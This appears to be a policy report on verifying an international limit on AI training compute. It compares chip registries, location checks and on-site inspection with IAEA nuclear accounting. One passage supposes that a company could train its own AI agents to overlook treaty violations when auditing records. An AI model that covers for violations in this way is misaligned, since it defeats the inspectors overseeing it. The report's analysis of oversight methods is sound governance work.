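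A large training run uses many chips, so it leaves snapshots on many of them. If a run used 10,000 chips out of a million and each saved a snapshot, inspectors who read the logs of about 300 random chips would have a 95% chance of finding a trace. If only half saved one, they would need to check about 600. Shavit's proposal excludes consumer devices and aims to keep models and data confidential. But it needs firmware that a determined government could not alter. It also needs a reliable way to prove that a declared run produced a given set of weights, which was an unsolved research problem.

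In later work, Scher and Thiergart assume a tougher opponent, a state with plenty of money and skill to put into cheating. They propose that a data centre record what each of its chips has been doing. Inspectors would verify as many of the entries as they could, and the operator would then have to show that the unverified chip-hours were too few for a banned run.

At the efficiency assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 94 million H100-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so inspectors would have to account for almost 90% of them to rule out one such run. The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, or 140 billion chip-hours a year, and the same run would use 0.07% of that. Inspectors can accept quite a lot of uncertainty at any one site as long as developers can't combine unaccounted chip-hours from many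 sites. If distributed training improves, inspectors will have to account for chip-hours much more completely.

Inspectors could verify entries in several ways, none of them easy. To re-run declared work, as the draft treaty proposes, they would need a data centre that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Measuring power use reveals less about the work and may not expose false entries if a state tries to disguise what it is doing. The more promising option, which the draft treaty also suggests, is to slow the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

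Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of their methods would need years of research before use, but they remained hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who can walk through the building and look at the screens doesn't need a tamper-proof chip to report what happens there. The obstacle is that the inspector would also learn things the company wants to keep secret.

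### Trade secrets and full access

How much a company has to reveal depends on what the inspectors are checking. To count chips, they need to know the size and location of the company's fleet. Companies often treat this information as confidential, but rivals can estimate it. To check a training run, inspectors may need to see code, data and experimental results. These are a large part of what AI developers sell, and someone who has read about a method can use it without taking anything from the site.

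Most research on verification tries to protect these secrets. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary by Choussat and Khoja, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, argues for giving up that protection. It proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk through offices and data centres and question employees. They could also read internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing, but could not change anything.

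Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and log every job sent to their chips. Inspectors would mainly need permission to read these records. They could start with the jobs that used the most compute and check whether each was allowed. They could also enforce more detailed rules than counting chips allows, such as limits on how long AI agents may work unsupervised or on what skills a company may add to a model after its main training. AI agents could help read the records. Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors use the company's own agents, but a trusted outside model would be safer because the company could have trained its own to overlook violations.

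Under the proposal, inspectors would follow a dozen or so companies closely, so it would matter much less whether those companies had one million chips or ten million. Inspectors would also have many chances to catch a violation, because a large training run involves hundreds of people who write messages, file reports and argue about results.

Choussat and Khoja reply that companies can't keep trade secrets from governments anyway. Staff move between firms, publish papers and post discoveries on company-wide chat, and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks. They conclude that open inspection would change little. This is the least convincing part of the argument. An inspector with access to the whole code base would get everything promptly and legally, whereas a thief gets pieces of information, often late, and risks being caught. Companies would also worry about commercial rivals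 in the inspectors' home country. They would suffer a real loss, though a government that feared a catastrophe might accept it on their behalf.

Whole-Lab Inspection also covers only the companies on the list. The five large developers for which Epoch AI has estimates were using less than two-fifths of the world's operational AI compute in December 2025. A government that wanted to cheat would more likely set up a secret project than break the rules in front of foreign inspectors. Choussat and Khoja would look for hidden projects by obtaining the main chipmakers' production and sales records, subtracting the compute that inspectors had seen, and checking satellite images and electricity use. They think this would let each side measure the other's chips with confidence. That may be right for new chips, but nobody outside China knows the size of the smuggled stock to within a factor of five.

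If either country refused or withdrew access, Choussat and Khoja would fall back on export controls, sabotage of suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. As a precedent for access, they cite the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Those inspections are good evidence that rivals will admit inspectors to sensitive places, but weaker evidence that they would open all their files, because the inspectors never saw the weapon designs.

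### Losing access to a handful of sites in Iran

In Iran, access is a bigger obstacle to nuclear inspection than the number of sites. The country has declared only 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), but the agency has not been able to enter the most important ones since June 2025.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its work in Iran when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on a procedure for new inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November.

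By late February 2026, inspectors had returned to each of Iran's undamaged nuclear facilities at least once, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify*. The visits stopped on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked again. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and is among the least worrying sites.

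An interim peace accord in June 2026 did not settle whether inspectors could enter Iran. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said it entitled them to, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). In November, Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*). A few days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that the inspectors had long been ready and that there was no technical reason to keep them out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

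The agency has meanwhile lost track of the most dangerous material. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the first attacks began. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or roughly ten of the "significant quantities" the agency uses to plan its work. In February 2026, its analysts used satellite images to spot vehicles near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The agency asked for access, and Iran refused. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of one of the 22 declared facilities, an enrichment plant that inspectors were about to visit for the first time when the bombing started.

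A gap of this length would be at least as serious for chips. Between June 2025 and November 2026, a site with 100,000 H100s could have completed about thirteen training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors who returned afterwards might find every chip in its rack, but they would have little idea how the chips had been used in between unless the chips had kept reliable logs.

Iran's complaints also point to a danger in declaring sites, because an enemy that obtained the list would know where to strike. The Associated Press reports that Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and insisted that the agency keep what it learned confidential. Large data centres are easy to see from space, so their addresses give away little, but inspectors would also learn which buildings hold the most important work and how they get their power. The draft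 superintelligence treaty allows air strikes as a last resort, which would give a government that distrusted the other parties a reason to tell inspectors as little as possible.

Ukraine shows how much a host country's cooperation matters. War has also kept IAEA inspectors away from some of its nuclear sites, but the agency says cameras and other equipment that send data to Vienna have helped it keep track of the material there. For 2025, it was still able to conclude that Ukraine's declared material had stayed in peaceful use. Grossi said in June that if inspectors returned to Iran, their first task would be to find out whether the seals were still intact and whether any material was missing.

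## Whether each chip can be accounted for

Seals and cameras are of little use unless inspectors also know how much material should be behind them. Nuclear operators and governments have kept records of this for half a century. Chip companies keep records too, but nobody is responsible for combining them.

### How nuclear accounting works

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a ledger for each "material balance area", which may be all or part of the plant. The ledger lists the type, weight and location of every batch of material, and every change since the last count. The IAEA's safeguards glossary has codes for these changes, which include imports, domestic shipments, accidental losses, waste and the uranium that a reactor uses up. A second set of records covers how the plant ran. Inspectors can use these records to check, for example, whether the plutonium in the spent fuel fits the power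 the reactor produced.

Each country that accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material runs a national accounting system. Its officials collect the operators' figures and report changes in stock to the IAEA. Operators usually take a physical count about once a year. After each count, the officials send the IAEA a list of the stock and a balance that compares the count with the ledger. Inspectors come during the count or soon afterwards, compare the books with the reports and measure some of the material themselves.

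A seal closes a container with a loop of wire or optical fibre, and nobody can open it without leaving a trace. If the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again, which saves a lot of work. Some reactors run for 18 months between refuellings, and inspectors rely on the seal and the list of fuel that went in until the operator next opens the core. If a seal is broken, someone has to measure the material again, though the break doesn't prove theft.

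The central calculation is short. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, an American government reference page, gives it in a form that amounts to:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

"Shipments" here includes everything removed from the inventory records, such as waste. Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 200 tonnes of uranium, receives 500 and ships 480. It should have 220 tonnes left. If the operator measures 219.4, 0.6 tonnes are unaccounted for.

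A gap of 0.6 tonnes in 500 is normal for bulk material such as powder, gas or liquid, because scales and laboratory tests are never exact and some uranium sticks to pipes and filters. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.3% at a uranium fuel factory. On 500 tonnes that is 1.5 tonnes, well above the gap.

Measurement error matters more at a reprocessing plant, where the expected error for plutonium is 1%. Japan's plant at Rokkasho should separate roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, so 1% is about 80 kilograms, or ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms. Because a loss of that size could fall within ordinary measurement error, the IAEA adds cameras, seals and frequent checks at such plants. The 1% figure dates from the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better.

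Fuel assemblies are different because inspectors can count them. If a plant handles only separate items, the amount unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result means somebody made a mistake or took something.

### Counting and identifying chips

Chips can be counted individually, like fuel assemblies. If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 3,000, sends 400 to another site and scraps 200, it should have 12,400. If inspectors find 12,397, three are missing, and weighing error cannot explain the difference.

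A correct total doesn't rule out missing chips, because an owner could replace working chips with dead ones. Chips are easier to fake than fuel assemblies, which are several metres long and give off radiation that inspectors can measure. A chip with its circuit board is about the size of a hand, and a label with a serial number is easy to copy.

Newer chips can identify themselves electronically. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip, which the chip uses to sign its reply to a challenge. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted the key could make another chip answer in its place. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but they doubt that it would withstand a determined government. Inspectors could make this substitution harder by having every chip in a building do a demanding calculation at the same moment, since one chip can't do the work of two. Researchers have also proposed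 identifying chips by tiny variations that arise in manufacture, but this method needs more work.

### One chip from the factory to the scrapyard

An Nvidia chip might pass through several companies before reaching a cloud company in South-East Asia. TSMC packages it in Taiwan, and Nvidia sells it to a server maker, which builds it into a machine with seven other chips. A distributor buys the machine and sells it to a reseller, who sells it to the cloud company. Three years later the cloud company sells it to a new owner, who has it repaired once and eventually scraps it.

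Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026), that each of these sales is an opportunity for smugglers. It also matters that the chip never enters the United States, so American police and customs officers have few chances to stop it. The table shows the records that such a chip would typically leave today:

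| Step | Records | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | The factory's production records | Routine reports to any government |
| Sale by Nvidia | Serial numbers, invoices and shipping papers | Often the final user |
| Server maker | A list of the parts in each machine; customs forms if it crosses a border | Serial numbers on most customs forms |
| Distributor and reseller | Invoices | Any link between one firm's invoices and the next |
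| Data centre | The owner's inventory, sometimes with Nvidia's monitoring software | A duty to report it |
| Resale | A contract between buyer and seller | Notice to the manufacturer or a regulator |
| Repair | A warranty claim, if the manufacturer does the work | Records of independent repairs |
| Scrapping | Perhaps a recycler's receipt | Proof that this particular chip no longer works |

Almost every firm in a chip's supply chain knows where it got the chip and who bought it. A regulator who could demand all the records and match the serial numbers could follow most chips at least as far as the first data centre. Autumn Dorsey, then a policy analyst at the Heritage Foundation, complained that "we have no idea where they go" (Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*), which is true of governments but too strong for the industry as a whole.

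Commercial records have an advantage over nuclear ones because two companies with opposite interests confirm each honest sale. A buyer who has paid for an expensive chip will complain if it doesn't arrive. The IAEA uses the same kind of check when it compares one plant's shipping records with the next plant's measurements on arrival. But the check fails if the buyer and seller are working together, as they normally are in a smuggling ring.

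### Proving that a chip is gone

Disposal is the hardest stage of a chip's life to document. Suppose a registry covers 5 million chips and owners scrap 2% of them each year. That makes 100,000 disposals a year that need proof. If a tenth of the reported disposals were false, 10,000 working chips would go untracked, as many as in the smallest serious violation that Baker considered.

Inspectors can recount the chips in a data centre, but not chips that have been shredded, so they have to check a chip before its owner destroys it. Nuclear operators follow a similar rule when they discard material. They measure it first, or estimate the amount from measurements, and dispose of it in a form that nobody can use again. They can also take waste off the main inventory and store it on site, where it stays under safeguards.

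A data centre could do the same by locking its dead chips in a sealed cage until the next inspection. If the 5 million chips were spread over 500 sites, each site would scrap about 200 a year. Inspectors could check them during an ordinary visit and watch a machine crush them. This arrangement would be much harder for an owner with 20 chips, who might not see an inspector for years.

Companies also replace chips before they wear out. If they did so every five years, they would retire about a million of the 5 million chips in a registry each year, ten times as many as in the illustration. Most of those chips would still work, and their owners would rather sell them than crush them. The registry would therefore have to follow second-hand sales to smaller and less familiar buyers, just as the chips became affordable to more people.

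### Proposed registries

In the registry Scher and Thiergart describe, chip owners and data-centre operators would tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and a sale would count as complete only once the new owner was registered. Governments would also declare their data centres, and inspectors would check that a random sample of the chips was present. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up the registry itself in less than a year.

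Another proposal is joint monitoring of a data centre's doors. Inspectors would record everything that entered or left, so they would not have to keep recounting what was inside. American inspectors did this for about two decades outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, where they checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. But someone could carry several chips out in a rucksack, so guards would have to search people as well as lorries.

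*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes two linked records as part of a system for halting dangerous training runs. In the first, chipmakers would report the number and type of advanced chips they produced and who bought them. The second would track each chip after manufacture, recording its serial number, owners, declared use and every transfer. Automatic checks would raise an alarm if, for example, a chip registered to one laboratory began reporting from another region.

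With both records, an international body could compare them and identify discrepancies more precisely than nuclear accountants usually can. If chipmakers reported sales of 8 million chips in a year and owners registered only 7.8 million new ones, the body would know that 200,000 were unaccounted for and could use the serial numbers to find which sales to investigate.

Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that chips are harder to track than many other goods, because factories make millions of them and they are easy to carry. They suggest using a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter. This would stop someone from secretly rewriting an old entry, but it would not help if the entry was false when it was made. Their other suggestion, denying software updates and technical support to unregistered chips, is more useful because it would give owners a reason to register even without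 inspections. However, a government with good engineers could probably do without the updates.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspectors can't visit every chip, so several proposals would have chips report where they are. Satellite navigation doesn't work well for this. The signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

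Most researchers prefer to time a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs it with its secret key and replies. No signal travels faster than light, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

The chip can be at most about 150 kilometres away for each thousandth of a second its reply takes. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in five thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. It can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

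A cheat can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. To make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore, a smuggler would have to copy the chip's key to a device in Singapore. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the network may be busy. A chip without an internet connection doesn't reply at all, and the owner may have a good reason for keeping it offline.

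Estimates of the checks' accuracy vary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for a law requiring them, puts the typical error at about 60 miles and says this is nearly always enough to identify the country. CSET's figure is about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The two figures are compatible, since one is an average and the other a best case. Even an error of 20 miles is too large to distinguish data centres in Singapore from those just across the strait in Malaysia.

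That level of accuracy suits export controls better than a treaty. An American export official mainly wants to know whether a chip is in China. A treaty inspector would still need seals, cameras or a visit to confirm that a chip is still in its declared building and not in a secret cluster nearby. Timing a message also can't identify the chip's user, who may be a customer in another country.

The cost of tracking chips seems manageable. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) more cautiously calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

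CSET compared timed messages with physical inspections, chips sent in by post, video inspections, inventory software and other electronic ways of locating a chip. Only timed messages and physical inspections met its standards for accuracy, security and repeated use. Its researchers then simulated more than 10 million combinations of conditions, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages in any of them. They would still send inspectors to follow up suspicious results. They also want one body to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several sales, and an independent organisation to run the servers.

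Location checks can't replace a registry, for the same reason that a single body is needed. Someone can notice that a chip has stopped replying only if they expected it to reply.

### What Nvidia has put into use

Nvidia began testing such a tool in late 2025. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) summarised a Reuters report that the tool used the delay in messages between chips and Nvidia's servers to work out which country or region a chip was in. Nvidia released the software, called Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026 as a free, optional service. Owners install a small program that lists their chips and reports faults. On the newest chips, it also checks daily that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its settings.

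On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers could then show American export officials which chips they had and where. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the company's new export measures matter especially to its partners in Malaysia and Singapore. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain what would happen to a firm that refused.

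This is a real change since most of the proposals appeared, but it covers a small share of chips. Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips, about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. According to Nvidia, its proof of identity also works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

The older chips may be capable of more than the product offers. Dorsey reports that researchers have demonstrated timed location checks on H100s. Nvidia's representatives also privately told Congressman Bill Foster that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), although the company's trade association had called it "potentially infeasible".

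A smuggler will not install the program, but the program can clear honest firms quickly and shorten the list of chips that investigators still have to look for.

### How ready the methods are

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, has rated 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, uses a scale with four levels, from methods that governments could use today to ideas that nobody has worked out how to build. These ratings bear most directly on accounting:

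| Method | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Searching trade data for diverted chips | Usable now |
| Physical inspection | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Location checks by tamper-resistant hardware | Needs research |
| Counting a chip's operations inside the chip | Needs research |
| Training runs that several governments must approve electronically | Speculative |

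"Near-term" means engineers have work to do but don't need a scientific breakthrough. Ansari based the ratings on published studies rather than new tests, and took the more cautious view where the studies disagreed. Nvidia's announcement in November suggests that the rating for software location checks was, if anything, too low.

The methods near the top of the table show where chips are. Ansari argues that a treaty would most need methods that show what chips have been doing, and those are mostly at the bottom. Ansari cites an estimate that building controls into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. After those five and a half to eight years, the few companies that dominate chipmaking may have lost some of that dominance. A registry could start much sooner because it doesn't depend on new chips.

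Ansari also thinks critics ask too much when they demand hardware that no government could break into. A state laboratory could probably open a chip and extract its key, but doing this to thousands of chips would be slow and expensive. It would be enough for tampering to leave marks that an inspector could find later, as it does on an IAEA seal. A hidden weakness planted by a government at the factory would be more dangerous, because every chip made there would have it.

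### Counting centrifuges in Iran

Baker's precedent for counting machines is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran agreed to leave about 6,100 centrifuges in place, less than a third of its total, and moved the rest into storage at Natanz. The IAEA monitored the stored machines continuously, and Iran could take them out only to replace installed centrifuges that broke.

Inspectors also kept count of the most important parts. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, the thin tube that spins, and some designs join several tubes with flexible rings called bellows. Iran gave the IAEA a full inventory of its tubes and bellows and reported every change. Inspectors could check the inventory, including the parts inside finished machines. Iran also declared the equipment that shaped the tubes, and the IAEA monitored that too. Monitoring of these parts was meant to last 20 years, twice as long as the main limits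 on the number of centrifuges.

Chip inspectors could copy this approach by counting memory stacks and packaged processors at the few plants that make them. If a plant received enough memory for a million chips but reported making only 900,000, it would have to explain the difference.

Parts of the Iranian system worked for about five years, but the system did not survive the collapse of the agreement, which the United States left in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving inspectors the recordings from the cameras at its centrifuge workshops, and in June 2022 it had the cameras removed. The IAEA later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made and could not restore this knowledge. Inspectors could still count the machines Iran showed them, but could not tell how many others there were.

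The same kind of gap would be much larger for chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about forty times as many TPUs as Iran had centrifuges in 2015. But inspectors would have more evidence afterwards, because TSMC, Broadcom and Google would each have their own records, whereas one government controlled everything in Iran. If a government ordered the companies on its territory to falsify their records, inspectors would have to depend on suppliers and customers in other countries.

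### Chips already sold

Governments could probably register most chips in use today. The five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and companies of that kind keep detailed inventories, so they could hand over a list within weeks if the law required it. To find the rest, officials would depend on old sales records. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult, but think that strong laws and the small number of chipmakers would help governments find a large share.

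The IAEA has reconstructed an old stock of nuclear material before. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors then went through years of operating records from its enrichment plant to check that the government had declared all the uranium. They found an apparent gap in the figures, but after further work concluded that the declaration was consistent with what the plant could have produced. The government cooperated and wanted to settle the matter, and only one plant had made the weapons-grade uranium.

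Smugglers will not cooperate with efforts to account for chips, and Tavenner cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, has traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through purchases by universities and shipments via South-East Asia. The Chinese government could find many of these chips if it chose to, by questioning the firms and universities that use them. Without its help, foreign officials could learn from sales records which chips had disappeared, but not where they were.

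Engineers could also add security to older chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-proof box that would contain the chip and a small second processor to report its location. They think the box would take one or two years to develop and another year to make and install. Fitting it requires having the chip in hand, so it would help keep track of registered chips but not find lost ones.

The chips already sold will matter less as companies buy new ones. If the world's total computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold by the end of 2025 would make up about 6% of it by the end of 2028. But officials will have to trace every chip sold before a registry opens. At that rate of growth, if a registry opened at the end of 2027, they would have to trace about 125 million H100-equivalents, two and a half times as many as if it had opened a year earlier.

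## Consumer chips and where to draw the line

A registry of AI chips would leave out most of the world's graphics processors, because people bought them to play games. Gaming cards and data-centre chips do much the same arithmetic, and Nvidia builds both from closely related designs. Exempting gaming cards therefore leaves some AI computing outside any control system. How much that matters depends on whether anyone can combine the computing power of many cards.

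### How much computing gamers buy

The market researcher Jon Peddie, in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, counted 12.5 million graphics boards for desktop computers in the second quarter of 2026. He gave 11.8 million for the first quarter in *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter* and 11.5 million for the end of 2025 in *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter*. GfxSpeak's *JPR* (2025) has his firm's figure of 12.0 million for the quarter before that. The year's total is therefore

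12.5 + 11.8 + 11.5 + 12.0 = 47.8 million boards

This is approximate, because the growth rates in the reports imply that the firm later revised its figures for some quarters. It also leaves out laptops and games consoles.

No public source gives the average speed of these boards, so any figure for their share of AI computing is an estimate. By the 8-bit measure that Epoch AI uses, Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, counts as 0.42 H100e and the much cheaper RTX 5060 as about 0.08. Most buyers choose the cheaper cards, so 0.1 is a reasonable guess at the average. If the stock of AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, companies bought about 19 million H100e in the year to June 2026. The gamers' share of new capacity was then

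(47.8 million × 0.1) ÷ (47.8 million × 0.1 + 19 million) ≈ 20%

The gamers' share would be 11% if the average were 0.05 and 27% if it were 0.15. The share is probably falling fast. Peddie expects board sales to shrink by 2.5% a year until 2030, and if sales of AI computing grow another 2.5-fold while the gamers' total stays level, the gamers' share will drop below a tenth within a year.

### What separates a gaming card from a data-centre chip

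The RTX 5090 and the B200, a data-centre chip, belong to the same Nvidia generation, Blackwell. Nvidia's published specifications and licence terms differ as follows:

| | RTX 5090 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 838 trillion; 419 trillion in the more precise mode that suits training | 4,500 trillion |
| Memory | 32 GB | about 180 GB |
| Memory speed | 1.8 terabytes a second | about 8 terabytes a second |
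| Link to other chips | 128 GB a second, through an ordinary PC slot | 1,800 GB a second, through Nvidia's NVLink |
| Driver licence | Forbids use in data centres, except for blockchain work | Allows it |

Arithmetic speed is the smallest obstacle, because a buyer can make up for slow cards by buying more of them. The 5090 cost $2,000 at launch, while Jensen Huang had put the price of a Blackwell data-centre chip at $30,000 to $40,000. Each operation therefore cost less on the gaming card, even in its slower mode.

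Memory is a bigger problem. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes for each parameter because the chips store the parameter itself, the latest correction to it and running averages of past corrections. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,120 GB before it has processed any data. Seven B200s could hold that, but it would take 35 RTX 5090s.

Once a model is spread over many cards, the links between them matter most. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and a slow link leaves them idle. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). NVLink sends data roughly 120,000 times as fast. With the simplest method, in which every machine shares all its corrections after every step, the time per step is

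time = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ upload speed

For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, this comes to about eight days per step. The model took about 235,000 steps to train, so the same run over home connections would last about 5,000 years.

A company that put gaming cards in one building could avoid most of that delay by connecting them with data-centre cables. Ten thousand RTX 5090s would count as 4,200 H100e on paper, or about half that in the mode used for training. The driver licence forbids this use, but it is only a contract, which a smuggler or a hostile government could ignore. Chinese workshops have already rebuilt the previous top card, the RTX 4090, with 48 GB of memory and a cooler that fits a server. A law that exempted anything sold as a gaming card would therefore miss some real data centres. The draft superintelligence treaty avoids this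 by counting the computing power and memory in one place, regardless of how the chips are marketed.

### How export rules treat gaming cards

The American government has treated the fastest gaming cards as strategic goods since 2023. Its export rules rate chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Compute Law Blog puts the threshold for the most tightly controlled category at 4,800 and lists China and Macau among the destinations that require a licence. An H100 rates about 15,800, according to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. The RTX 4090, at about 5,300, and the RTX 5090, at about 6,700, both exceed the threshold. The RTX 5080, the next card down, rates about 3,600. It is exempt because the controls don't cover chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data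 centres.

The 2023 rules also let exporters of gaming chips above the limit notify the government in advance rather than apply for a full licence. Nvidia instead made slower versions for China, the RTX 4090 D and later the RTX 5090 D, both just under the 4,800 limit. Chipmakers design to the limit, as home computer owners warned in the argument over Plan A.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on chip exports to China. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limits as a performance rating below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The RTX 5090 is well below both,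 so a seller could apparently apply for it too, though the government had data-centre chips in mind.

Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the regulations still contain a worldwide licence requirement for the top category. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing the rule that made the requirement worldwide, and shops in Europe sell the RTX 5090 freely.

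China has its own restrictions. According to Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026), the Financial Times reported that China put the RTX 5090D V2, a further cut-down version, on its customs ban list on 15 May 2026.

American shoppers began to notice the controls in autumn 2026. Micro Center, an American electronics chain, now asks anyone who buys an RTX 5090 to show identification, say where they will install the card and promise to keep it in the country (Morales, *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*, 2026). Federal guidance on diversion recommends this kind of paperwork but doesn't seem to require it, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026). The form has no space for the card's serial number, according to a report on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网, *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书*, 2026).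 The shop collects a good deal of personal information from honest customers, but an investigator who found a smuggled card in Shenzhen could not use the form to trace it.

### The case for leaving small computers alone

Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to avoid this sort of intrusion, so the first of their five safeguards excludes small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing from the controls. The main reason is privacy, since a government that tracked home computers would learn a great deal about people who pose no danger.

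They accept that this has a drawback. Some specialised models could be dangerous without much computing power, and Sastry and colleagues give military uses as an example. The Chinese satellite company's model for spotting aircraft and ships needed 16 Nvidia A800s, which about two dozen RTX 5090s can match in 16-bit training arithmetic. Models in biology and chemistry can need even less computing power. In 2022, scientists at an American drug-design company reported that they had reversed the goal of one of their models so that it searched for poisons. Within six hours, running on the company's own server, it had generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Somebody would still have to make the poison, which is harder, but no plausible limit on chips would have stopped the search.

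A gamer can also run a finished model. If software compresses each parameter to four bits, an RTX 5090 can hold a model with about 50 billion parameters. The largest open models have around a trillion parameters and would need at least 16 such cards.

Controls on large clusters do not prevent these uses, so governments would have to deal with them in other ways, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or dangerous chemicals. Sastry and colleagues also advise governments to review regularly which hardware they control, so the exemption need not be permanent.

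### Training across scattered machines

Small computers would matter far more if people could combine them to train large models. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power of leading ones such as xAI's Grok 4. Several groups have since published new runs. A standard approximation for the work involved is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

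where tokens are the short pieces of text that the model learns from. The last column compares each run with Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4:

| Run | Hardware | Operations | Share of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | About 20 groups of eight B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.005% |
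| Orion-100B (June 2026) | 48 A100s in five data centres | 7 × 10²⁰ | 0.0001% |

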